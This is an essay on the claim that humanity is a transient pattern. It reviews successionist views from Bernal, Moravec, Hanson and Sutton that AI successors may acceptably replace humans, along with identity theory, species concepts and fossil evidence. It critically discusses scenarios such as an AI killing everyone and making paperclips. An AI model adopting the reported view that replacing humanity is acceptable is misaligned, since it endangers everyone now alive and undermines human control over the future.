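# Humanity as a transient pattern: whether to benefit our descendants or to guard against catastrophe

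## The argument and where it came from

Transhumanists want to use technology to change the human body and mind. They hope for longer lives and stronger faculties, and some hope to copy minds into computers. Many of them, along with some futurists who would not use the label, think of humanity as a temporary arrangement of traits, recent in origin and certain to change. This is the transient-pattern claim. Some who accept it argue that beings unlike us will follow us in any case, so people today should try to do the most good for those beings and worry less about catastrophe. This advice once circulated mainly in speculative books, but over the past decade it has reached people who build artificial intelligence (AI), some of whom expect our successors to be machines.

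No single text sets out the whole argument. Pieced together from several authors, it runs like this:

1. Humanity is a pattern, an arrangement of traits that happens to hold for now, and has no fixed essence.
2. The pattern is recent and arose by accident.
3. It will change whatever anyone does.
4. So the loss of its present form is no special loss.
5. What matters is the good of those who come after.

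Therefore effort should go to benefiting descendants, not to averting doom.

"Descendants" means everyone who comes after us and derives from us, whether by birth, copying or design. "Successors" means those descendants who differ so much from present humans that it is doubtful whether they count as human. Artificial minds would certainly be successors, and some other descendants may be too.

The claims about pattern, origin and change are descriptive, and evidence from fossils and genomes bears on them. The claims about loss and what matters are value judgements, and accepting the descriptions doesn't commit anyone to them. Someone who knows their house will fall down within two hundred years may still mind very much if it burns tonight. Even together, the five steps don't establish the conclusion, because nobody can benefit descendants who never exist. How much more the argument needs depends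 on what "doom" means.

### What doom means

Suppose an engineered disease kills everyone and nothing derived from humans that matters morally remains. If catastrophe means this kind of extinction, without successors, the argument becomes a reason to guard against it. If the good of those who come after is what matters, an event that leaves nobody to come after is about the worst thing that could happen. Preventing it is a way of benefiting descendants, and every other way depends on it. The certainty that humanity will change doesn't make this outcome less bad, because the pattern would not have changed into anything.

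Doom can also mean that we have descendants, but their lives are wretched, cruel, or empty. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Nazis were humans too, and that people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on when AI successors would be acceptable, raises the concern about emptiness. An AI that wanted only paperclips would still study physics, because physics helps with making paperclips, but it might have no use for music. The conclusion's contrast between averting doom and benefiting descendants disappears for this kind of doom, because averting it is the same as benefiting them.

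Another kind of doom is the killing of everyone now alive, which could happen even if successors then flourished for a billion years. The five steps don't apply to those deaths, because they concern the form of a species, and a person who dies has not changed form. Nearly everyone, including most of those who would welcome a world without humans, agrees that the early and violent death of eight billion people would be bad. An author who recommends calm about these deaths would need to claim that the gains to successors outweigh them, which is a much larger claim than step 4.

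The argument is strongest against the fear that the human form will disappear over many generations, with nobody killed or made worse off. People who warn of catastrophe usually have something worse in mind.

In biology, a species is extinct when no living member remains. The word is ambiguous when applied to humans, because a species can also disappear by evolving into another one, which biologists call pseudoextinction. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that people could either serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer) and then fade out, or merge with the machines. He thought the merger was "probably our best-case scenario". Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile commentary that quotes these lines, counts the merger itself as the extinction of our species, so Altman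 and his critic could agree on every event and still disagree about whether humanity had survived.

The transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of an existential catastrophe in 2002. It is an event that wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. A world tyranny that could never be overthrown would qualify even if everyone survived. The replacement of humans by thriving successors might not qualify, since intelligent life from Earth would go on. "Catastrophe" alone, in the sense of doom, is broader and covers both human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of the future's potential value.

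Expected value, the usual tool for comparing uncertain outcomes, is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the future is worth 100 units if things go well, and the chance of doom is one in ten. If doom leaves nothing, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, and removing the danger altogether would add 10. If doom is just as likely but means replacement by thriving successors, whose future someone values at 80, the sum becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98, and removing the danger adds only 2. If the successors are miserable and their future counts as −50, the sum is 85 and removing the danger adds 15. These sums leave out the deaths of people now alive, and anyone who thinks those deaths matter in themselves has to subtract something for them.

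### From Darwin to the "mind children"

The biological part of the argument is the oldest. At the end of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin wrote that, judging from the past, "not one living species will transmit its unaltered likeness to a distant futurity". He also hoped that naturalists would give up their "vain search" for the essence of the term species. These remarks cover the lack of a fixed essence and the certainty of change (steps 1 and 3) for species in general, but he did not say where humans in particular were heading.

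Darwin's next sentence fits the argument much less well. He expected very few living species to have descendants in the far future, because most species in each genus, and all the species in many genera, had died out without leaving any. He thought the survivors would be common, widespread species from large and dominant groups. Humans are common and widespread, but our genus has only one living species. On his account, species usually die out without descendants and only exceptionally turn into something new. He was still cheerful about the future, because the succession of generations had never been broken and no cataclysm had desolated the whole world. This is weak evidence, since any creature able to look back will find an unbroken line of ancestors, however narrowly they escaped extinction.

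Seventy years later, the young Cambridge scientist J. D. Bernal applied the idea to people in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). A newspaper notice from that December, *The Man of the Future*, described his theme as a future in which science cuts man adrift from the earth, takes away his body, suppresses most of his desires and finally abolishes his separate individuality. Bernal wrote that this would amount to "virtually a new species or several new species", and he put the chance of it, or something like it, at about even. He thought mankind might instead stabilise and stay much the same for millennia. He also described human societies as recent products, which is part of step 2.

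Bernal also worked out how the change might happen. Scientists, technicians and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, would alter their bodies and gradually separate from everyone else. The rest, well fed and at peace, would notice too late to do anything about it. This could be seen as a new species leaving humanity behind, or as "the humanity that counts" changing together and leaving behind those "too stupid or too stubborn to change". If the world had no room for both, the better organised beings would have to reduce the numbers of the others in self-defence. A gentler alternative was for the altered humans to colonise space and leave the old mankind on Earth, in a human zoo so well run that its inhabitants never suspected. Descendants could therefore flourish in the same scenario in which living people die, a possibility that the five steps don't cover.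 It is hard to tell whether Bernal was recommending any of this. He ended the chapter by asking whether people who had seen such a future would turn away from it or would change their desires to serve it.

Bernal distinguished "the future of desire and the future of fate" on the book's first page and complained that human reason had never learnt to separate them. His complaint applies fairly to the inference from "this will happen" to "this is no loss".

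The family language came later, from robotics and AI. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in 1988. In 1994 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Scientific American* that robots would inherit the earth, but as our children. Anyone who calls a robot a child is claiming kinship with it, and that kinship allows step 5 to cover heirs who share none of our DNA.

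The best source for the vocabulary of patterns is *A Cosmist Manifesto* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010). Cosmism is his name for a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the universe. He values humans as sentient beings and "complex pattern-systems", but does not regard them as uniquely important. In *Joy, Growth and Choice*, a chapter he posted online, he defines growth as the creation of new patterns out of old ones and accepts that some old patterns may have to be lost. He adds that growth needs continuity, with the old patterns expanded and improved, so replacing them all would not count. Asked to choose between a static, fascist world of humans and a joyful, free world without any, he picks the world without humans.

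That is step 1 and much of step 4, but Goertzel did not draw the conclusion. He thought such a choice extremely unlikely ever to arise, and he rejected the forcible abolition of humans because it would violate choice, one of his three central values. He also took the risk of catastrophe seriously. He sat on the board of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group that watches for threats to the survival of the species, and called its work worthy, though he doubted that anyone could yet assess the risk from technologies that did not exist. He saw a strong argument that well-meaning developers should move fast, because many uncoordinated parties, some of them military, were already developing dangerous technologies and might otherwise annihilate everyone. He thought a guarantee of lasting human welfare would be "bloody hard to come by".

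The economist Robin Hanson comes closer to the full conclusion. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette in 2023, he borrows the phrase "mind children" from Moravec and Minsky and appeals to natural selection to argue that future AIs are "literally our descendants". He concludes that people should free them to adapt and to choose what they become. But much of the article makes a different argument, that doom is improbable. Hanson argues that progress comes in many small gains, and that AIs were still "at least decades" from being able to replace people in most job tasks and much further from being able to overpower everyone. If he is right about that, people can worry less without a theory of patterns, and the theory would not console the people killed if he is wrong. The argument about probability should be kept separate from the one about descent because it rests on a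 2023 forecast, which can go out of date.

Many people who accept that humanity will change deny that AI successors would be our kin. In the short online essay *why i am not a successionist*, the author would prefer a future in which "our actual descendants" spread over the planets, even if they spread more slowly and produced less total good than an AI successor could.

Richard Sutton, whom Patel interviewed, is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial, error and reward. His four-part argument concludes that succession to digital intelligence or to augmented humans is inevitable, which is step 3 in its strongest form. He has also come close to step 4. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he says that the light of humanity "can go on without meat humans". When a journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity,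 he answered that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Yet he told Patel that whether to count AIs as our offspring is "our choice", and that change ought to be voluntary. It is hard to see how a voluntary succession could include a massacre, or what consent would add if succession is inevitable. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, told Jacobin that people such as Sutton were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that he thought this should be a crime.

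### Who holds such views now

The view that it is acceptable or good for artificial minds to take humanity's place is now called successionism. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by the journalist Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025 on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace humanity. Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the event, compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether we shouldn't hand the flame to AI if AI could spread it further. He said that moral aspirations need not stay tied forever "to 23 chromosomes", and the audience applauded loudly.

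Over drinks afterwards, the guests described the different futures they wanted. Some were transhumanists, who hope to keep a version of humanity going on better hardware. Others were posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind. A biologist looked forward to humans merging with AI and the result being allowed to direct its own evolution. He added that only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human text and so, in his view, the human spirit would live on in them. This is an extreme form of the transient-pattern claim, because it counts the pattern as saved even if every person who carried it is gone.

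It is unclear how common the view is. Samuel calls it influential and no longer fringe, and notes that the symposium drew people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help to shape American AI policy. But attendees did not necessarily agree with the view. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to say that AI should stay a tool. Faggella told him that he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him, which suggests that the view is uncommon elsewhere. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* summarises an interview in which Sun, a writer who has spent time among AI builders, gives a more modest picture. She says that most have other motives, including money, and that a smaller group holds what she calls "successionist-lite" views, meaning indifference to who runs the future or a mild preference for machines.

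But some of that smaller group are prominent. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Google co-founder Larry Page argued at a 2015 birthday party for Elon Musk that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and accused Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism in 2022. Its followers want to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, and Verdon has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

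*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) argues that the idea spreads because it relieves a strain on people who work on a technology they believe may be deadly, by giving them a story in which they are heroes and the future is good. This unflattering explanation may well be true, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

A person can expect human control to end and still dislike the prospect. *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture by an OpenAI employee speaking for himself, describes an unspoken belief that market competition will push people out of running the economy because human managers will only slow their companies down. The lecturer does not call this a positive vision. Samuel accepts in Vox that nobody can expect humans to look the same in a thousand or a million years, but she still rejects successionism, arguing that value is always value to someone and that we are valuable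 to ourselves.

The clearest counterexamples are transhumanists who fear catastrophe. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and also popularized the term "existential risk". Critics often complain that he fears doom too much. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* reports this complaint from Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, who objects that Bostrom lets tiny cuts in the risk of extinction outweigh the certain death of many people now alive. Right or wrong, that ranking is close to the opposite of advice to stop worrying. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, also defends transhumanism and holds that no future is possible unless people manage existential risks.

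Toby Ord, a philosopher best known for his work on existential risks, looks forward to "heights of flourishing" far above present life, with "trillions of years" in which to reach them. *The End Is Only the Beginning*, in The American Scholar, replies that the problem with saying this future awaits "us" is that human minds and bodies can develop only so far. If so, those who reach Ord's heights will no longer be quite human, and they will get there only if nothing kills off their ancestors first.

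## What it means to call humanity a pattern

Whether the people who reach Ord's heights would still be human depends on what humanity is. According to step 1 of the argument, it is a pattern, but transhumanists use that word in two ways. Sometimes they mean that a person is a pattern in how a brain and body are organised, and so could survive in other material. At other times they mean that the species is a pattern of traits shared by a great many people. Either claim could be true without the other. If everyone alive moved their mind into a computer and had no children, every person might survive even though the species would be gone, whereas normally the species outlives its members.

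### A person as a pattern

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) imagined brain surgery on a patient who stays awake throughout. A robot surgeon examines a clump of about a hundred neurons, writes a program that imitates it, and connects the program to the rest of the brain. The patient has a button that switches between the neurons and the program. Once the patient is satisfied that pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon cuts out the neurons and moves on to the next clump. By the end, the brain is gone and a computer does all the patient's thinking.

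Moravec assumed that engineers would one day manage this. He used the story to support what he called pattern identity, the view that the essence of a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body", whatever machinery supports it. On this view, the person continues if the process does. The rival view, which he called body identity, is that a person lasts only as long as the material of their body does.

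In *Who am I?*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2002) wrote that the molecules in his body change completely within weeks, so he is like the pattern water makes in a stream as it rushes past rocks. He exaggerated the speed, since the DNA in most neurons lasts a lifetime, but his argument depends only on a person outliving most of their material. The stream illustrates this well, but it is a poor picture of humanity's future as transhumanists describe it, because they expect the pattern itself to disappear.

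### Surviving to a degree

A pattern can survive in part, and then "is it still me?" may have no clear answer. Suppose a surgeon could replace any fraction of you with parts from somebody else. You would obviously survive if none of you were replaced, but not if all of you were. It is hard to believe that one extra cell somewhere in between would determine whether you survived.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Personal identity* (1971) that identity is all-or-nothing only in its logic, and that what underlies it is a matter of degree. He focused instead on two psychological relations, connectedness and continuity, which the University of Kentucky course notes *PHI 350 Parfit* define. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering what an earlier person did or carrying out what they intended, and can be strong or weak. Continuity needs only an overlapping chain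 of such links. A woman of eighty may remember nothing about being six, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being six. She is therefore continuous with the child she was, though hardly connected to her.

Parfit called what matters in survival Relation R, which Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, defines as a combination of connectedness and continuity "with any cause". Moravec's computer could therefore preserve Relation R, because the cause need not be a brain. Parfit was inclined to think connectedness more important than continuity. In a second paper from 1971, *On "The importance of self-identity"*, he suggested that weak connections might justify someone's indifference to their own distant future, and that we could talk of a life as a series of successive selves.

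He also invented beings to test these ideas. The lecture notes *PHL471* list people who divide, people who fuse, and immortal bodies whose personalities shift. Someone with an immortal body might share no memories or aims with the person who had it a thousand years earlier. Nobody would have died, but it would be odd to tell the earlier person that they had nothing to lose.

### The trouble with copies

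Suppose a machine records your body, destroys it, and sends the record to two receivers, each of which builds a perfect replica. Each replica remembers your life and thinks it is you. The standard objection, given in a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that the replicas can't both be you. Identity is transitive, so if both were identical to you, they would be identical to each other, but they are two distinct people. And since they are equally good copies, there is no reason to choose one over the other.

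The handout also uses brain transplants to argue against the answer that neither is you. You would presumably survive if a surgeon moved your whole brain into a new body. You would presumably also survive if the surgeon moved only half of it, since people have lived on after losing half their brains. Now suppose each half goes into a different body. The only difference is that the other half survives too, and it is hard to see how that could turn survival into death.

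Moravec replied that the sentence "I am not jelly" is one message however many books contain it, and that it lasts until every copy is gone and everyone has forgotten it. In the same way, he argued, two new replicas are one person in two places, so destroying one right away kills nobody. Once they have had different experiences, they become two people. If you let both live for a year and then kill one, he wrote, you are "the murderer of a unique human being". He admitted that he couldn't say how far they had to diverge before they became two people.

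Calling a person a pattern makes them something like a tune, which many orchestras can play at once. But a copy who is about to be destroyed may reasonably care about his own survival, even if another copy will live on. Moravec attributed such feelings to evolution, which shaped us when each person existed in only one copy. That explains the fear but doesn't show that it is mistaken.

Kurzweil largely conceded the objection. If someone copied him in his sleep and proposed to dispose of the old body in the morning, he wrote, "I may beg to differ", because the copy wouldn't be him. He then argued that replacing a person bit by bit has the same result as copying the person and destroying the original, so gradual replacement must also be the end of that person. Yet his body replaces its own material all the time, and he left this puzzle unresolved. One solution, which he didn't adopt, is to deny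 that the two procedures are equivalent, because in gradual replacement each new part has to work alongside the old ones and there are never two candidates for being the original person.

Parfit accepted that you can't be identical to two survivors, but denied that this matters. Your relation to each of them has everything that your relation to a single survivor would have except uniqueness, which depends on whether another survivor exists elsewhere. He later defended a criterion of identity that required enough of the same brain, so a replica would not be him, but he still held that being destroyed and replicated would be about as good as ordinary survival.

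This seems the best of the replies, because it doesn't require anyone to settle how many people there are. But if survival comes in degrees, a person who changes enough has largely ceased to exist. Moravec himself expected minds in machines to trade memories until each contained mostly other people's experiences and "larger, communal egos" replaced individuals. By Parfit's standard, everyone involved would slowly disappear.

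### Three accounts of a species

Moravec moved easily from persons to the species because he thought of both in terms of stored information. In his article *After Life* (1989), adapted from *Mind Children*, he described DNA as a tape of about a billion bits and learning as a faster kind of evolution. But a species has no memories or intentions of its own. The blogger philosophersbeard observes in *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter* that it lacks the psychological cohesion of a single human life. We can't tell from Moravec's surgery or Parfit's relations when a species has survived, so the claim that humanity is a pattern needs an account of what a species is, and three such accounts are in use.

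The oldest account treats a species as a type. Just as an atom is gold if it has 79 protons, wherever it came from, a creature is human if it has the defining human traits. Most biologists gave up this idea after Darwin, because individuals vary so much that hardly any trait belongs to every member of a species and to nothing else. Philosophers who define humanity by its abilities still use something like it. Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’* cites Toby Ord, who would count any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to as part of humanity, and Nick Bostrom, who uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth. Both definitions also depend on origin, so they exclude aliens, however intelligent.

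The biologist Michael Ghiselin proposed in 1974 that a species is a single thing spread out over space and time, and the philosopher David Hull defended the idea for years. A species in this sense is a lineage, whose members belong to it through ancestry, as in a family, rather than through shared properties, as with samples of gold. A child born without the capacity for speech or reason is therefore as human as anyone else. A creature on another planet that matched us gene for gene would not be human, and if our lineage ended, no later species could revive it by evolving the same traits.

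Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, described a species as a cluster of traits that certain causes tend to keep together. For humans these causes include interbreeding, the way embryos develop, and shared conditions of life. No single trait is required, and someone can lack several and still be human. Both the traits and the causes can change over time. Boyd accepted that some borderline cases would have no right answer.

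### A chain of generations

Suppose we list a hundred human traits, some bodily and some mental, and one more of them changes permanently in our descendants every thousand generations. Children always resemble their parents about as closely as they do now, and descendants a thousand generations apart differ in only one of the listed traits. But after 90,000 generations, which is more than two million years if a generation takes 25 years, only ten of our traits are left. This rate is invented, and the real one would have to be estimated from fossils and genomes.

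On the type account, humanity dies out at some point in the chain. If "human" means having at least seventy of the hundred traits, it dies out after link 30. A different threshold would change when this happens, but any exact threshold implies that at some point human parents had children who weren't human. A defender can say that "human" is vague, as "bald" is, and that there was no exact moment, though the creatures at link 90 are still not human.

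On the lineage account, everyone in the chain belongs to one unbroken line, but whether they belong to one species depends on the rule for when a species ends. Some biologists hold that a species ends only when it splits or dies out. By that rule, the creatures at link 90 are *Homo sapiens*, however strange we would find them. Other biologists divide a long lineage into successive species once enough has changed, which again requires counting traits.

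In Boyd's account, the causes behind shared traits matter more than the number of traits shared. As long as the descendants keep mating, growing in wombs and being raised by one another, much the same causes hold the changing cluster of traits together, and there is a fair case for calling it one kind throughout. If the people at link 40 stopped mating and grew their children from edited designs, the case would be far weaker, even though their traits had barely changed.

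Parfit's two relations also fit the chain, by analogy. If we call two links closely connected when they share at least fifty traits, then link 0 is closely connected to link 50, and link 50 to link 90, which shares sixty traits with it. Link 0 and link 90 share only ten, so they are not closely connected. Continuity therefore runs the whole length of the chain, but the links after link 50 are not closely connected to us. People who value humanity for what humans are like have reason to worry about that, while those who value their descendants as family may not mind, as long as nothing breaks the chain.

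### Replacing a link

In a variation of this case, minds designed by engineers replace the people at link 20. They have artificial bodies but the same eighty of our traits that the natural link 20 would have had. They then build their own successors, which change at the same rate as before.

If humanity is a type, this makes no difference. The designed minds pass the test of seventy traits, and their successors fail it after link 30, as before. Artificial heirs therefore count as part of humanity most easily under the type account, provided that the list of essential traits doesn't include living tissue.

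If humanity is a lineage, the human line ended at link 19. Robin Hanson avoids this result by calling AIs literally our descendants, which stretches descent to include design. That may be reasonable, but people also design bridges and novels, so he needs a way to say which products are offspring. Resemblance is the obvious candidate, but then shared traits determine what counts as a descendant, and the word "descendant" adds less than it appears to.

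On Boyd's account, the designed minds probably belong to a new kind that resembles ours, because engineers' choices have replaced mating and growth as the cause of the shared traits. Dolphins and sharks likewise have similar shapes for different reasons. Someone could answer that if the designed minds grew up on human language and teaching, some of the causes that shape humans would still shape them. That is a real reason to count them as our kind, and a better one than the bare claim that the human spirit lives on in any mind that has read our books.

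The verdicts change again if link 20 consists of scanned copies of the people at link 19. Parfit would think that everyone at link 19 had what matters in survival, but a biologist who thinks of species as lineages would record an extinction. They could both be right, because Parfit is talking about persons and the biologist about a species.

### Extinction with and without successors

If we divide an unbroken lineage into species by their traits, a species undergoes pseudoextinction when its descendants change enough to count as a new species. If a species ends only when its lineage splits or dies out, the same change isn't even a pseudoextinction. In an exchange in Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Émile Torres calls the case in which *Homo sapiens* becomes a new posthuman species "phyletic extinction".

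In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) counts at least six kinds of human extinction and defines three of them. Terminal extinction happens if our species disappears entirely and forever. If we also leave no successors, it is final extinction as well. Normative extinction happens if we do have successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. In the Daily Nous exchange, however, "terminal" extinction includes the absence of successors.

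Torres imagines genetic engineers producing posthumans within a generation or two, after which the remaining *Homo sapiens* die out. This would be terminal extinction without final extinction. The same would be true if humans slowly dwindled away alongside a population of intelligent machines, which Torres describes as a separate lineage of replacements. If an AI killed everyone and then made nothing but paperclips, that would not be final extinction either, because the AI would be our successor. But if the AI felt nothing, it would be normative extinction. Anyone who counts only successors that matter morally would consider this no better than an asteroid that left the planet empty.

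The definitions affect what people appear to agree about. Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that two people can both oppose "human extinction" while one hopes to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other hopes to replace it. The second person counts the replacements as human.

Finneron-Burns adds cases in which humanity arguably ends even though humans survive. A man and a woman might live through a catastrophe but be unable to rebuild the population. A virus might take away everyone's ability to reason, or every life on Earth might become wretched. She concludes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so all three cases count as its end. Replacement by uploaded minds or AI also counts, even if they can do everything we can. To explain why the bodies matter, she borrows an idea from the philosopher Bernard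 Williams. Who does the science and writes the music can matter to us even if it makes no difference to the universe.

In a footnote, she presumes that most scholars of existential risk wouldn't mind if humans evolved into another species of *Homo*, because the new species would probably have greater abilities than ours "due to the way evolution works". But evolution favours whatever leaves more offspring, which isn't always greater ability, and elsewhere in the paper she mentions Bostrom's scenario in which humans evolve to be numerous and unintelligent. Bostrom is more careful, saying that leaving our species behind might be very desirable, depending on what we changed into.

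### Patterns worth keeping

Philosophersbeard argues that a species is "merely a taxonomic unit", with no projects or interests, and so its end can't matter. This is persuasive if we leave an unbroken chain of descendants, since it is hard to say why anyone should mind that, in a few million years, no creature will be physiologically compatible with us. But the essay applies the conclusion to every kind of extinction, including the kind that leaves nobody. It concedes that people care about their children's future and the institutions that protect it, and that these would also end if there were no more humans, but it maintains that we still wouldn't care about the species itself. That may be so, but the distinction might not help a parent who had lost everything they cared about.

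The essay's other argument is that nobody would be left to notice humanity's end. This argument doesn't depend on humanity being a pattern, since it would apply equally well if humanity had a fixed and eternal essence. Anyone who accepts it should also be untroubled by the prospect of dying painlessly in their sleep.

Step 1 does establish that if humanity has no fixed essence, there need be no line that our descendants must never cross. People who fear crossing such a line, regardless of what changes, are probably afraid of losing a word. "Human" may be like "teenager", which stops applying to people when they turn twenty and does them no harm. But "healthy" and "conscious" can also stop applying to someone who goes on existing, so we have to look at what has changed to judge whether the loss is harmful.

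A loss is also not trivial just because the thing lost is a pattern. Grinding the Great Sphinx to powder would preserve every grain of its limestone but destroy the arrangement that makes it the Sphinx. Moravec thought that people were patterns and that the rest was jelly, so on his view a killer destroys a pattern. He called it murder to destroy a copy of a person once the copy had lived his own life for a year.

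Some philosophers go further and hold that humanity has value of its own, beyond the welfare of the people in it. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo argues against this view. If he is right, it may be no loss in itself if our successors lack human traits, as long as their lives go at least as well as ours, though extinction without successors would still be a loss.

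## How recent and how changeable the human species is

Successors who lack human traits might arrive in seven hundred years or in two million, and the difference matters greatly to people now. According to steps 2 and 3 of the argument, the human pattern is recent, arose by accident and will change whatever anyone does. Fossils and ancient DNA give some idea of how far this is true and how fast the pattern could change without genetic engineering.

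### A young species

Specialists now widely recognise the fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco as the earliest known members of our lineage, according to *Dentition of the Mugharet El'Aliya Fossil Human Maxilla, Morocco*. Miners uncovered the site in the 1960s, and it has since yielded an almost complete skull, an adult braincase and a child's lower jaw. Experts disagreed about these fossils for decades. *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* recounts that one early opinion classed them as African Neanderthals about 40,000 years old, and a later one as early *Homo sapiens* from about 160,000 years ago. In 2017, Jean-Jacques Hublin and colleagues described further finds in *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco and the pan-African origin of Homo sapiens*, and the estimated age rose to about 315,000 years, give or take 34,000.

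The date when our species began depends on how much resemblance to us we require. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, mention that the Moroccan braincase may be more primitive than ours, and their most cautious starting point is a set of Ethiopian fossils about 195,000 years old. Someone less strict could go back much further. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* describes fossils from a quarry in Casablanca, about 773,000 years old, that combine primitive traits with others resembling those of later *Homo sapiens*. The combination of traits that we call human seems to have developed piece by piece, so it has no single starting date.

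Whether 300,000 years is recent depends on how long species usually last. Biologists estimate this by counting extinctions per million species-years, which is equivalent to tracking 10,000 species for a century. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate of two, which implies that the average species lasts about half a million years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected several other estimates of mammal extinction rates. One, from fossils, is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which means a species lasts about 560,000 years on average. Another is 0.4, which gives 2.5 million years. A far lower rate of 0.023 comes from the family trees that geneticists reconstruct from living species. It would mean an average of more than 40 million years, but critics object to estimating extinction rates from surviving species.

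Among hominins, the group that includes humans and our closest extinct relatives, the median time between a species' oldest and youngest known fossils is about 620,000 years. Fossils of the very first and last members of a species are unlikely to be found, and correcting for such gaps in the record raises the median to 970,000 years. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

By these standards *Homo sapiens* is young, though not extraordinarily so. We can't infer much about its future from its youth, because in many groups of organisms species die out at a roughly constant rate regardless of age. At 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, a species has about a 98% chance of lasting another 10,000 years. These durations also don't show that species usually turn into something else, since a species can vanish from the fossil record either by evolving into another species (pseudoextinction)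 or by dying out.

### Whether we are an accident

Step 2 is right if "accident" means only that nobody planned *Homo sapiens*. But biologists dispute whether creatures like us were unlikely to appear. The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought they were. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding the tape of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about half a billion years old, and replaying it. He believed that luck had largely decided which of those animals left descendants, so different ones would survive the second time and probably nothing like a human would evolve.

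Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist who had studied the same fossils, drew the opposite conclusion in *Life's Solution* (2003). He collected cases of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits, such as the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates. If only a limited number of designs work well, lineages may keep evolving them, and something with our kind of intelligence was likely to appear eventually.

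Convergence also happens within our own species. According to *The genetic architecture of human skin pigmentation*, many East Asian populations evolved lighter skin without the main variants responsible for it in Europe. But because Europeans and East Asians started with almost the same genome and faced similarly weak sunlight, their example is poor evidence about what would happen after half a billion years of different chance events.

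Eyes have evolved many times, but human-like intelligence has evolved only once as far as anyone knows, and we can't tell from a single case whether it was likely. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to get around this problem by considering when humans appeared. In the usual version of his argument, humans appeared after Earth had been habitable for about four billion years, with perhaps one billion left before the Sun makes it too hot. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect humans to have appeared much earlier. If it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it will appear on very few planets, and mostly near the end of that period. Carter concluded that our ancestors had got through a small number of very improbable "hard steps".

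Daniel Mills and colleagues (2025) replied in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that humans may have appeared late because the planet became suitable late. Large animals, for instance, need plenty of oxygen, and for most of Earth's history the air contained too little. Each step may have been fairly likely once conditions allowed it. A step that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the first lineage crowding out the others or the others leaving no trace. If Mills and colleagues are right, Carter's timing argument fails, though humans may still have been improbable.

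The brain makes up about 2% of our body weight but uses about a fifth of our energy at rest (Klotz 2026, *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*). Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, Klotz regards general intelligence as a response to particular conditions, such as rapid change and social competition, and as a waste of energy where life is stable. This view lends some support to Gould, though the conditions that favor intelligence are not rare.

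People who call humanity a transient pattern often add that we evolved by accident. This is strange, because the accident doesn't support being calm about our extinction. If Gould was right, nothing like us would be likely to evolve again once we were gone, which would normally be a reason to take more care of us.

### The breeder's equation

We can estimate how quickly natural selection could change us with a formula animal breeders use, R = h²S. R is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on to their children. The selection differential, S, is the trait's average among a generation's parents, counting each parent once for every child, minus its average across the whole generation.

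Height has a standard deviation of about 7 cm. Suppose its heritability were 0.4 (it is really higher). If parents were taller than their generation's average by 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.7 cm, their children's generation would be taller by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 standard deviations, or a little under 3 mm. If this continued for 25 generations, or 700 years at 28 years per generation, the average would rise by a full standard deviation, and the average person would be taller than 84% of people had been at the start.

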